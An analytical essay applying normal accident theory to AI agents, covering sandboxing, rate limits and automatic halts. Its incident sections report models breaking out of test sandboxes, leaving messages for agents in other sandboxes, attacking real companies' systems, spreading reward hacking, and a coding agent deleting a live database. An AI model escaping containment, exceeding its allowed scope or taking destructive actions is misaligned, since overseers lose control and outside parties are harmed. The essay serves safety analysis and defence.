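A network can have fewer visible parts than older software and still be complex. Bianchi and colleagues describe how older translation software worked in separate steps, with checks that could catch an error before it reached the next step. A modern network does the whole job at once, so it lacks those checks. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that treating a large general-purpose model as a single component hides the many parts, inputs and human decisions that went into it.

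The network's coupling is looser than its internal workings might suggest. Each layer of calculation passes its results straight to the next with no slack, but the network only produces an answer. A bad answer does no damage until a person or another program acts on it, and the user can discard it. On its own, then, a trained network still belongs roughly where Bianchi and colleagues put the AI of 2022.

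An AI agent completes a task by taking a series of actions through tools, such as running code or sending messages. As of late 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, whereas Bianchi and colleagues could still describe AI systems as highly specialised and unable to start tasks they weren't designed for. Each action changes the conditions for the next, and someone who checks only the finished work may find a long chain of effects already in place.

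An agent's permissions largely determine how tightly coupled it is. If it edits a spare copy of a program, people can discard its mistakes by deleting the copy. If it can send money or erase the only copy of a database, a mistake may be irreversible within seconds. The same model can therefore be near the bottom of the chart in one product and near the top in another.

Tools also create connections that nobody intended. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes security tests in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet.

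**Many agents and services.** Agents now also work in large teams, so the main reason for the loose placement in 2023 no longer holds. If several agents are copies of one model or depend on one online service, a flaw in the model or a failure of the service can affect them all at once. This is called a common-mode failure. Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (November 2026), Sumer Vaid found that cheating spread this way.

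Speed makes these connections more dangerous. Maas worried about a "flash war", in which competing military systems would trigger one another, much as trading programs have in sudden market crashes. Agents that carry out one another's requests without review belong in the dangerous quadrant. A team of agents that can only send proposals to a person with time to study them is still complex but much more loosely coupled.

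**The developer's cycle**, the widest of the four systems, includes the people and software that train, test and release each model. AI now writes most of the leading developers' code and does a growing share of their research, including some safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents at Anthropic look for ways to reduce ten measurable failures, such as deception, in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

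That is a benefit, but it also creates a feedback loop. If AI helps to write both the code that trains a new model and the tests that should catch its flaws, one blind spot could affect both. The developer's cycle has more slack than an agent with live permissions, because people can repeat a test, postpone a release or keep using an older model. Whether they do depends on production pressure. If managers cut testing time because a competitor is about to release something, they tighten the coupling even though the code stays the same.

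All four of these systems are highly complex, but how tightly coupled they are varies widely. The shift that Bianchi and colleagues expected has happened wherever agents act quickly and without review on important systems.

### Can researchers measure the position?

Hopkins, who questioned whether Three Mile Island was a normal accident, also complained that normal accident theory had no criteria for measuring complexity and coupling. Few people had tried to test the theory, according to *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001). The most developed attempt was Frederick Wolf's work on refineries.

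In his doctoral research, Wolf estimated the largest number of states each refinery could be in. He based this on the refinery's processes, the points where they connected, and the quantities operators controlled at those points, such as temperature and pressure. Ten controls with three settings each, for example, would give 59,049 combinations. He judged coupling by the type of process, treating continuous production as more tightly coupled than batch production. The refineries he rated as complex and tightly coupled had more accidental releases, fires and explosions. This supports Perrow, although a refinery with more equipment also has more places where something can leak.

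In *Normal accident theory validated*, Wolf (2002) examined 70 American refineries from 1993 to 1997 and found a statistically significant relationship (p = .01) between a refinery's available resources and its accidental releases of hazardous substances. He suggested that tight coupling may come from managers' budget decisions as well as from the manufacturing process. A correlation can't establish this, but the suggestion fits Perrow's account of production pressure. If he is right, coupling can change while the equipment stays the same.

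Sammarco (2005), in *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems*, tried to measure complexity in software. Sammarco, an engineer who worked on mine safety for the US government, used a system for controlling office lights. He drew its requirements as a graph in which arrows connect each variable to the others it depends on, and he tested 15 measures of the graph's structure. One of them counts the independent paths through a graph:

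**paths = arrows − points + 2**

A chain of four points has three arrows, so it scores 3 − 4 + 2 = 1. A more tangled graph, with seven arrows connecting the same four points, scores 5.

Thirty-two volunteers used simpler and more complex versions of the light controls in a simulation and rated them from 1 to 5. The analysis left out four whose answers looked unreliable. In one set of tasks, the median predictability rating was 4.38 for the simpler version and 2.42 for the more complex one. Five of the 15 measures correlated with the ratings, the path count most strongly.

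So people found the system harder to predict when it scored as more complex. Sammarco acknowledged that he had tested only one system, on a fairly uniform group, most of them in technical jobs. He also noted that his measures covered only three of the 13 attributes he took from Perrow's theory and couldn't predict accidents.

We would learn little about a neural network from Wolf's count of states or Sammarco's count of paths. If a language model accepts 1,000 words from a vocabulary of 50,000, the number of possible inputs has about 4,700 digits, so Wolf's count would rate every such model as extremely complex, whether it behaved well or badly. Sammarco's formula would give a single layer that connects 1,000 inputs to 1,000 outputs a score of 998,002, both before and after training.

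The methods are more promising for the software and organisation around the network. A developer could map an agent's tools, permissions and shared services, and count the paths by which one failure could reach something important. Following Wolf, an auditor could compare the number of consequential actions agents take with the staff and time available to review them. These figures could show whether a system was becoming more tightly coupled, though they wouldn't give its exact position on Perrow's chart.

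### Evidence that a system had left the dangerous quadrant

A good safety record would not be enough. *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* points out that a system that has never had a normal accident could still have one. AI also changes so often that much of any long record would describe older models with different tools. The evidence would have to come from the system's design, as it does for air traffic control, and from deliberate tests.

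A system can leave the quadrant for complex, tightly coupled systems by becoming either simpler or more loosely coupled. Universities, for example, are outside it because they are loosely coupled, even though they are complex. To test coupling, an operator could plant faults without warning the staff, then compare the time before the damage becomes irreversible with the time people take to notice the fault, understand it and stop it. Williams and Yampolskiy list four things that affect the outcome: the delay before an AI output takes effect, how visible the system's state is, how much attention people pay, and how easily they can correct a failure.

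If serious damage took a day to develop and ordinary staff reliably stopped it within an hour, the system would have slack. The operator should also disconnect a model or service to see whether the rest keeps working and whether people can finish the job another way. These tests should be run under normal workloads, because a special team with nothing else to do would make almost any system look safe. Even then, the tests can miss system accidents, because people can plant only the faults they have thought of, and system accidents come from combinations nobody expected.

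Lower complexity would be harder to show. Developers could predict how a change in training or a new tool will affect a model in unfamiliar situations, and then test those predictions. If they were usually right and could quickly explain their errors, that would be good evidence that they understood the model. Lindsey's account suggests that today they would often mispredict the effects of alignment training. Experience should help, since interactions that baffle a new operator can become familiar, but frequent new models undo some of that familiarity. For now, loosening the coupling looks like the more realistic way to move frontier AI out of the complex, tightly coupled quadrant.

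### Does the theory fit AI?

There is a good case that Perrow's chart misses much of what goes wrong with AI. Kroll and colleagues argue that people often misremember disasters as freak results of complexity, when the hazards were well known and organisations failed to act on them. One of their AI examples is a model that helped decide which American patients got extra care, using past healthcare costs as a stand-in for how ill they were. Because Black patients spent less on care for equivalent conditions, the model underestimated their needs.

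This would be a component failure accident in Perrow's terms. The developers chose a bad measure, and the harm followed directly from it. Better incentives and more sceptical reviewers would probably have helped more than loosening the connection between two pieces of software.

Kroll and colleagues define an AI system to include data, staff, incentives, buying decisions, and political and economic forces. That helps investigators find causes outside the model, but it is less helpful for placing AI on the chart, because almost any organisation looks complex when defined that broadly.

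Perrow's chart also leaves out misuse, since deliberately using a model to do harm isn't an accident. Williams and Yampolskiy reviewed 92 incidents in a public database and found some malicious intent in only eight. But that was in 2021, when models were much less capable, and each incident counted equally, whether it was a minor embarrassment or a death. The other 84 incidents weren't necessarily system accidents.

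A model that pursues a wrong goal is the hardest case for Perrow's theory. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* criticises Perrow for apparently assuming that accidents require a failed component. The Mars Polar Lander crashed although its legs and its software both did what they were supposed to do. The legs produced a false signal as they unfolded, and the software registered it as a landing and shut down the engines too early. Perrow's idea of unplanned interaction can stretch to cover that accident, since the designers had overlooked how two working parts would affect each other.

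Perrow's theory is harder to apply to a capable model that works around its safeguards. If two independent safeguards each fail by chance once in 100 attempts, both should fail about once in 10,000. That calculation no longer holds if the model searches for the weak point in each. Williams and Yampolskiy recommend that operators of more advanced AI take security precautions as if the AI were a weak human adversary. This advice comes more from computer security than from accident theory.

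These objections limit what the chart can explain, but they don't show that the placement is wrong. Perrow thought system accidents were a small minority of accidents at nuclear plants, and he still put the plants in the dangerous quadrant. Most AI accidents could likewise be component failures even if connected agents belong in that quadrant. What happened in Anthropic's security tests looks like a component failure, because a tester could have anticipated that a misconfigured connection would let a model reach real systems.

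Slack can also help with failures of that kind by giving people time to cut the connection. It offers less protection against a model that conceals what it is doing, because people may not realise they need to cut it.

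## Sandboxing AI systems

A sandbox is an environment that limits what a program can read, change and connect to. These limits are in place before anything goes wrong, whereas cutting an agent's connections afterwards works only if people notice the problem in time. For an AI agent, the sandbox is usually a temporary computer that carries out the agent's actions while the model runs on other machines. The model sends a command, such as one to edit a file, and the sandbox executes it and returns the result.

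Sandboxes differ in which links they cut:

| Type | Links it cuts | Links it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Full isolation | All network connections to outside systems, including the internet | The link to the model, and any results people take out |
| Restricted permissions | Access to particular files, accounts and commands | Everything the remaining permissions cover, at full speed |
| Filtered network access | Connections to anything outside an approved list | The approved services, and whatever those services connect to |

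An agent with full permissions in an isolated sandbox can destroy everything in it, but people can delete the sandbox and start again. An agent that can only read a company's database can't erase it, but if it also has internet access, it can send the contents elsewhere. If the agent can reach only approved services, much of the sandbox's security depends on those services. If many sandboxes use the same service, one flaw in it can compromise them all.

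### Tests that reached real systems

Before releasing a model, developers test how well it could carry out a cyberattack. One common test is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model gets a fictional scenario and has to retrieve a secret from another machine on a simulated network. Several leading developers have used exercises built by Irregular, a security testing company.

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar incidents. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three incidents in which Claude models entered the real systems of outside organisations. In August the company found a fourth, from January. All four happened in exercises built by Irregular. The prompt stated that Claude had no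 internet access, but a configuration error had left that access open.

In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and attacked it in four runs. It gained access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful code in a public software library. The code stayed up for less than an hour, and 15 outside systems ran it. In a third exercise, an internal research model broke into an unrelated company, then recognised that its target was real and stopped.

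Other developers had the same problem. Meta confirmed in August that its Muse Spark model had exploited a security weakness at another company, and blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular (Gold, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). In September, Google confirmed that Gemini models had entered three companies' servers in May, also during a test by Irregular. The models reportedly retrieved no information (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*).

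Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the later disclosures to the same issue that Anthropic had reported first. This was a common-mode failure. Anthropic, Meta and Google are competitors and train their models separately, but a mistake by their shared supplier affected all three.

The failures began when Irregular named its fictional company without noticing that the name matched a real domain. Irregular and Anthropic also misunderstood each other about whether the test machines had internet access. Nobody checked the connection properly before the runs began, and nobody watched them live. Anthropic's prompt set no limits on where the model could search. The models also ran without the safeguards on Anthropic's released products, because the test was meant to measure what they could do unaided. Two of the affected organisations had noticed nothing when Anthropic contacted them.

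Like the relief valve light at Three Mile Island, the prompt reflected what people had intended and not the actual state of the system.

Irregular also had little time, typically 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations. It estimated that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Someone who watched a few hundred runs would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong, but a company that runs hundreds of thousands of tests should expect events this rare. If anyone had spotted the January incident, it would have been a warning months before the others.

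### System accident, component failure or misaligned conduct?

The open connection was a foreseeable fault, so these look like component failure accidents. A normal accident in Perrow's sense also requires that everyone tried very hard to be safe, which was not the case here. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) concedes that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

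One part of the Mythos 5 incident was harder to foresee. The model published its code so that the fictional company would install it. The 15 systems that ran it apparently all belonged to security companies that scan new software for threats, and the model then entered one of those companies' databases. This unplanned interaction between the exercise and a security company is the kind Perrow described, although it could happen only because of an ordinary mistake.

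In July, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been given false information and had, arguably reasonably, mistaken real systems for simulated ones. In September it revised this view, concluding that the models had also behaved badly in two ways. It called these biased reasoning, meaning selective interpretation of evidence to justify continuing, and recklessness, meaning a willingness to risk harm to finish a task. It also admitted that in July it had relied too much on the models' statements about their beliefs.

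The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Researchers showed the outputs the model had received during the incident, one at a time, to separate copies of it. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly made this judgment in its written reasoning for about 1% of its actions.

The researchers then restarted the run from just before the model committed to publishing the code, and changed the evidence it saw. Stronger signs that the network was real raised the share of runs in which the model said its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead with publishing in about 45% of runs either way. Only a plain statement that it had reached a live machine on the public internet stopped it from publishing the code by the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish in 22% of runs.

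The research model's decision to stop is less reassuring than it first looked, because the model usually continued the attack when researchers reran it from similar points. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack.

Anthropic ultimately concluded that the configuration error was the immediate cause, and that it exposed a second failure in the models' behaviour, which testing before release had missed. The company also believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. That seems right, and it means the three labels are compatible. These were component failure accidents in which one of the failed components was the model's judgement. Perrow's categories are of little help with that component because a model, unlike a valve or a pump, chooses what to do next.

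### Chance failures and deliberate searches

Barriers in the industries Perrow studied mostly have to withstand chance failures, such as a corroded pipe. A sandbox has to contain a capable agent, which tries many ways to finish its task and uses whatever works. A gap that an accident might never expose can therefore become a likely way out.

The research model in Anthropic's third incident scanned roughly 9,000 targets before it broke into one. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one system in 5,000 has a weakness an agent can use. A stray connection to a single system would then find a weakness 0.02% of the time. A search of 9,000 would find at least one with a probability of:

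**1 − (1 − 1/5,000)^9,000 ≈ 83%**

The systems are no weaker in the second case. The search makes the difference, so engineers can't estimate a barrier's safety from how often it fails by itself.

Still, the incidents involving Irregular prove only part of this, because the models used a connection that was already open. In a statement quoted in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), the company said there had been no "sandbox escape", and Anthropic also found no deliberate attempt to escape.

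OpenAI's case is better evidence that agents will also try to get past a closed barrier. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its sandboxes had no general internet access, but agents could install software through a shared internal service that had internet access to download packages. Although OpenAI had tested this arrangement, agents found previously unknown flaws in the service and used it to reach the internet and to leave messages for agents in other sandboxes. OpenAI rebuilt the service in early July, but by 8 July agents had found another way out. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for answers to their test.

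If chance had caused the first breach, the repair might have been enough. Against agents that kept searching, it closed one route.

How hard agents search for workarounds depends partly on the task. The test had 898 problems, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the problems that agents discussed in their messages were among those 198. Anthropic now tells its testing partners to confirm that an exercise has a solution, because agents faced with an impossible task often look for ways around it.

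Training also affects whether a model tries to escape its sandbox. In Anthropic's simulations of ordinary programming and data work, Mythos 5 tried to get past the sandbox boundary in 59% of runs, the later Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. These results may not carry over to real work, but they suggest that capable agents do not always try to breach every barrier.

Sandboxes may also teach models to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure. Anthropic suspects that its own training has this effect, because many of its training environments are simulations. During training, Mythos 5 sometimes justified reckless actions by reasoning, correctly, that a website was fake. Such reasoning becomes dangerous when a supposedly closed sandbox lets the model reach real systems.

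### The case for isolation

Isolation still helps, because an agent behind a barrier has to find a way through, and the search takes time and leaves traces. OpenAI's agents first obtained unintended internet access in late May and entered Hugging Face's systems only in July. An internal team at OpenAI had noticed some of the activity in May, but its significance didn't reach the people who later handled the response. The barrier had provided about six weeks of slack, and OpenAI failed to use it, much as the staff at Fermi failed to act on months of warning from the hot sodium.

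Isolation also limits how far damage can spread. With a working barrier, the Mythos 5 run would have ended with some useless code on a machine that Anthropic could delete.

An instruction is weaker protection than a sandbox. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. When this was the last thing Mythos 5 had read before acting, the model stopped at once in 90% of runs. When three of the model's own turns came in between, it stopped in only 40%. Assuming that the model will stay in scope is weaker still, since nobody has told it what to avoid.

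Anthropic now asks testing partners to verify that the sandbox is isolated before every evaluation. By default, the only outside connection should be to the model's own service, and the access keys should stay outside the sandbox. Partners should write "You should not access the internet" in prompts rather than "You do not have internet access", because the first remains true even if the network is misconfigured. They should also have the model try to break out under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. Having the model search for flaws is a sensible way to test the sandbox, but the next model may find flaws that this one missed.

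Nuclear command systems provide a precedent for simply disconnecting critical systems. Nancy Leveson, one of the engineers who called Perrow too pessimistic, considered them in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2019), a paper for the Nautilus Institute. She argued that only the most basic cybersecurity techniques have been highly successful, such as the air gap, which means leaving a critical system with no network connection to anything else. She credited the absence of a nuclear catastrophe largely to conservative engineering, including a reluctance to put software in critical functions.

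An air gap protects a trusted system from outsiders, whereas an AI sandbox protects outsiders from a system that people don't fully trust. Both work by removing a connection, and a connection that doesn't exist has no software flaws to exploit.

Leveson also described how a test can have real consequences when its boundary depends on software. In one case, a Navy pilot followed instructions to fire a dummy missile at the aircraft ahead, but an antenna was in the way, so the software substituted a live missile that was in a better position. In another, based on an analysis of American missile defence, an operator could switch a launcher from simulators to live interceptors. The control software might take a short time to register the change, and until then it could send the launcher a command meant for a test. No component had failed in either case. A sandbox that people can open and close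 by changing a setting has the same weakness, which is a good reason to check the connection itself as well as the setting.

Leveson expected intruders to get past boundaries eventually, and wanted systems in which they could do no harm once inside. For an AI sandbox, that means keeping anything dangerous, such as passwords or a service with its own route to the internet, out of reach after the first breach. OpenAI has since adopted a version of this rule, designing its new controls so that one compromised sandbox or supporting service can't by itself give access to the internet.

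### The cost of disconnecting an agent

An agent is useful largely because of the systems and information it can access. An isolated agent can't book a flight, answer a customer or look up this morning's news. Any safety measure raises the question of how much usefulness is lost, and this is therefore the hardest question for sandboxing.

The safety tester Irregular argues that exercises are less realistic without internet access, because real attackers use the internet, and an unrealistic test may understate what a model could do after release. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in a separate test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. Anthropic still allows tests with internet access, but says it will first work out with the tester whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes beyond the test's limits.

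Isolation limits some jobs much more than others. A mathematician who wants a proof and a company that wants an agent to find mistakes in a copy of its accounts both lose little if the model works in isolation. Programming is in between, because the agent can work on a spare copy of the software but often needs to download packages. OpenAI's shared service existed to meet that need. A developer could instead put approved packages in the sandbox before the run begins. This removes the live link, but somebody has to choose the packages and keep them up to date, and the agent will sometimes get stuck because one is missing.

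That annoyance creates production pressure. Someone with a deadline may open a connection for one job and forget to close it, or add another service to the approved list because a customer asked for it. Each exception may be reasonable at the time, but after enough of them the sandbox no longer blocks many connections.

An agent's work also has to leave the sandbox to be useful. Code written in perfect isolation can still do damage once a company installs it, so isolation postpones some risks until people use the work. Someone can at least inspect the code first, with no agent acting in the meantime. An agent that answers customers or manages a live system would lose most of its value if it had to wait for that kind of inspection. Its operator can restrict its permissions, filter its connections or have a person approve its most serious actions, but the agent can't do its job without some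 of the connections that make it dangerous.

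## Rate limits and automatic halts on agent actions

When an agent needs live connections, its operator can still limit how quickly it uses them. Perrow's first test of coupling was whether a process can wait, and much of what agents do can wait. For example, an agent sorting invoices can usually take its next step a minute later without harm.

Operators can add time in four ways. A rate cap limits how many actions an agent takes per minute. A budget limits its total actions, file changes or spending. A delay holds each action in a queue before it takes effect, so someone can cancel it. An automatic halt stops the agent when a measurement crosses a threshold, such as ten errors in a row.

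### How much harm happens before anyone steps in

A simple formula shows what each measure does:

**harm before intervention = action rate × detection time × harm per action**

Detection time here means the whole period from the first bad action until someone stops the agents. Suppose a flaw affects 200 agents, each taking 6 actions a minute, and detection time is 20 minutes. The agents would take 24,000 actions in that period. Capping each agent at 1 action a minute would reduce the total to 4,000. At $5 of damage per action, the cap would reduce the loss from $120,000 to $20,000.

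| Measure | Calculation | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 × 6 × 20 | 24,000 |
| Cap of 1 action a minute per agent | 200 × 1 × 20 | 4,000 |
| Budget of 50 actions per agent | 200 × 50 | 10,000 |
| 15-minute delay before actions take effect | 200 × 6 × (20 − 15) | 6,000 |
| Automatic halt after 2 minutes | 200 × 6 × 2 | 2,400 |

The budget is the only measure in the table that ends the harm even if neither people nor software ever detect the problem, although it looks weak in this example. After a full day, the capped agents would have taken 288,000 actions, while the agents with a budget would have stopped at 10,000. A delay longer than the detection time prevents all the harm if people can find the bad actions in the queue and cancel them. An automatic halt is useful only if the problem shows up in what the operator chose to measure.

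The formula also assumes that slowing the agents doesn't slow detection, but it can, because people often notice a fault only after the damage has piled up. If the staff in this example notice after 24,000 bad actions rather than after 20 minutes, they take two hours to notice under the cap, and the damage is the same. A cap helps most when detection doesn't depend on the amount of damage, as with a check that runs every ten minutes.

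Slowness has a price too. A job of 120 actions takes 20 minutes at 6 a minute and two hours at 1 a minute.

### What a rate cap lets through

In April 2026 a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the entire live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses, along with its backups. The deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the agent needed only one command to the company's cloud provider. Even a rate limit of one action a day would have allowed that command.

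A delay suits this kind of action better. According to the news site Botcrawl, the provider, Railway, later recovered the data and changed its system to delay deletions made through this route.

A cap on each agent's actions also doesn't limit the number of agents. If 1,200 agents each take 1 action a minute, they do as much per minute as the original 200 did at 6. This can happen without anyone trying to evade the cap, since a manager who finds the agents too slow will probably start more of them, and some agents can start others. The operator therefore has to limit the total number of actions by all agents on a particular database or bank account. That is difficult when the agents belong to different teams or companies. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) lists coordinating budgets and throttles across agents, tools and tasks as an open problem.

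### Limits that stop nothing

On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost over $460 million in one morning, although the account where the problem appeared had a limit of $2 million.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how a Knight technician failed to copy new code to one of eight servers, where customers' orders then activated obsolete code. That code had once had its own limit, a counter that stopped it from trading when it had filled a customer's order, but Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without retesting the code. The server therefore kept trading, and turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes.

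The unwanted shares collected in the account with the $2 million limit, but nobody had connected the limit to the software that sent the orders. Staff had to watch a screen that didn't show the limits, raised no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion. If the positions had grown at a steady pace, they would have passed $2 million in under a second. Knight already had an automatic shutdown for some strategies of one trading group.

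Companies are now repeating the mistake with AI agents. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, recounts a case from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google's security consultants. A financial services company used an agent to resolve discrepancies in its accounts. A corrupted record made one of the agent's tools fail, and the agent kept trying to fix the problem, making over 15,000 paid calls to other software in under an hour. It ran up a bill of about $50,000 and disrupted live transactions.

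That is more than 250 calls a minute, at about $3.30 each. A $500 budget that cut the agent off would have ended the spending in well under a minute, but some controls only send a message. According to Guildwise HQ's *Provider spend caps as the last brake for an AI agent team* (2026), OpenAI's spending alerts notify a customer's staff but don't block further requests; blocking them requires a separate hard limit. Anthropic's service refuses requests once a customer reaches a limit it has set.

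Even a hard limit may not work. *Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on setting spending limits before an agent starts, reports that the researchers' own software had not been enforcing its limit, although everything an operator could inspect looked correct. The researchers could have found the defect by asking "what test fails if I delete the enforcement?" That question is useful for any limit, and Knight might have found its broken counter by asking it.

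### Halting a market

Financial markets offer the best evidence on automatic halts, because many fast programs interact in them and regulators keep detailed records. Of two well-known halts, one seems to have helped and the other seems to have backfired.

On 6 May 2010, in what became known as the flash crash, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about 36 minutes. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) examines trading records for the E-mini, a contract whose value follows an index of 500 large American companies. According to the official report, which the paper quotes, a fund company began using an automated program at 2:32 p.m. to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

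That was a kind of rate cap, but a poor one, because it rose with everyone else's activity. Trading volume during the crash averaged nearly eight times its earlier level, so nine per cent of it was almost three-quarters of the whole market's volume per minute earlier in the day. Limiting an agent to a share of total traffic would create the same problem, since the limit would loosen just as activity got out of control.

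By 2:45:28 the E-mini had fallen 5.1%, and the exchange's software paused trading in it for five seconds. Traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no trades went through, according to the financial education body IFM. When trading resumed, prices steadied, and they rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes. The program that had started the selling kept running until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The recovery therefore began while that program was still running, which suggests that the pause broke the chain of reactions. But this is only one event, and prices might have recovered without the pause.

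The five-second pause was too short for anyone to diagnose the crash, but it could help because many of the traders were programs, which can gather new offers to buy in that time. An advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but might be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

The pause also covered only the E-mini. Between 2:40 and 3:00, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 other securities went through at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices. The market never fell far enough to trigger the exchanges' market-wide halts. Regulators soon added pauses for individual securities.

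China's experience was much worse. At the start of 2016 its stock exchanges introduced a circuit breaker that halted the whole market for 15 minutes when the main index moved 5%, and for the rest of the day when it moved 7%. On Monday 4 January the index fell 5%. When trading resumed, investors rushed to sell before the second halt could lock them in, and the index reached the 7% threshold within seven minutes, according to Bloomberg's *China's seven-minute selling frenzy that shook global markets* (2016). On Thursday the index hit both thresholds again after only 14 minutes of actual trading, according to the World Economic Forum's *What just happened to China’s stock markets?* (2016). The authorities dropped the breaker that night.

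The Chinese regulator said the circuit breaker had done more harm than good but denied that it was the main reason for the slump (Reuters, *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout*, 2016). Kim, Suardi and Zhao found that the halts failed to stabilise the market and contributed to its volatility (*Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*). Economists call the rush towards a threshold the magnet effect. They still disagree about whether it occurred in China, and some who examined intraday trading found no sign of it.

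If the magnet effect was real, two features of the Chinese design probably made it worse. The second halt shut investors out for the rest of the day, so they had a strong reason to sell before it, whereas a five-second pause barely delays a seller. The thresholds were also so close together that the first halt worked as a warning of the second.

Some limits for AI agents also have closely spaced thresholds. *SPOQ* (2026), which describes a system for running teams of programming agents, recommends a warning at 80% of a budget, a slowdown at 90% and a halt at 100%. In one of its trials, a runaway agent spent only about $15 before anyone noticed, and a warning is useful at that pace. With a $500 budget, the accounting agent would have gone from 80% to 100% in about seven seconds. A person could not have acted on the warning in that time, so only the automatic slowdown and halt could have limited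 the spending.

### Limits and halts for AI agents

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind consider markets in which AI agents buy and sell on people's behalf. They argue that agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, so people will often be unable to supervise them live and must set limits in advance. They treat the flash crash as a warning that trouble in such a market could spread to the ordinary economy. They also suggest giving agents a separate currency, which would partly insulate people's money from the agents' trading.

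*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) considers a future network of agents that together can do most of what humans can. It proposes circuit breakers that would respond to signs such as a sudden rise in transactions between agents, one group taking over an unusual share of resources, or agents creating new tools unusually fast. The response would start locally, for instance with a rate limit on the fastest agents, and could escalate to a pause on all non-essential activity. Someone would analyze each halt, and full activity would resume only after they had classified the problem.

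The DeepMind researchers would also withhold details of the monitoring from the agents to make it harder to game. That might prevent a rush like the one in China, where every investor knew the thresholds, but it would also keep honest users from planning around a halt.

Tomašev and colleagues also suggest a tiny tax on each interaction between agents to discourage floods of requests, though they acknowledge that such taxes have risks. Kirilenko and colleagues rejected that approach for finance because they expected fast traders to pass the cost on to everyone else, with the least sophisticated investors paying the most. They preferred short pauses followed by an orderly reopening. For safety, a pause seems better than a tax, because a tax deters only agents whose owners care about the money, and an agent stuck in a loop will keep paying it.

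The limits developers have built are simpler. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026) tests defences against attacks that trick agents into wasting resources, and its experiments limited each task to 100 model calls, 400 tool calls and 35 minutes. *From Skills to Talent* (2026) describes a system that organises agents like a company. By default it times out a task after an hour, and it pauses work when the agents exceed their budget. The design guarantees that work ends in bounded time only if the models and tools keep within the time limit.

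*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) proposes a more selective halt for agents that maintain large computer systems, based on progress rather than speed. Its circuit breaker stops an agent and hands the matter to a person when the agent has repeatedly failed to repair the same thing, or when its change hasn't improved the problem that prompted it. This would probably have stopped the accounting agent after a few failed repairs, long before the bill grew large. The design also forbids agents to delete anything in live systems, which guards against the single disastrous command that a rate cap lets through.

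There is little field evidence on how well rate limits and automatic halts work for agents. The case for limits rests on arithmetic, a handful of incidents, and an analogy with markets. The DeepMind proposals concern a future economy, and nobody has tested them on a working one. The caps in the other papers are experimental settings, defaults or recommendations. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of accident rates at companies with and without such limits, or checked whether agents in ordinary use hurry or cut corners as they approach a limit.

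### Using the time

Extra time helps only if someone can notice the problem, understand it and reverse it before the time runs out. Knight's losses built up over 45 minutes, but the warnings began well before the market opened at 9:30 that morning. Starting at 8:01, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the faulty code. The emails weren't designed as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

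After the market opened, senior staff soon saw the positions growing but couldn't tell where they came from, because the account combined trades from several sources. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working properly. That activated the obsolete code on those servers too, and the losses grew. With a longer delay, they might have found the real cause or made the same mistake later.

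Good records can make it quicker to find out why an agent stopped. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a review of agents that help run computer networks, recommends keeping every tool call with its result and having the agent report why it stopped. The reason matters because "budget exhausted" calls for a different response than "evidence missing".

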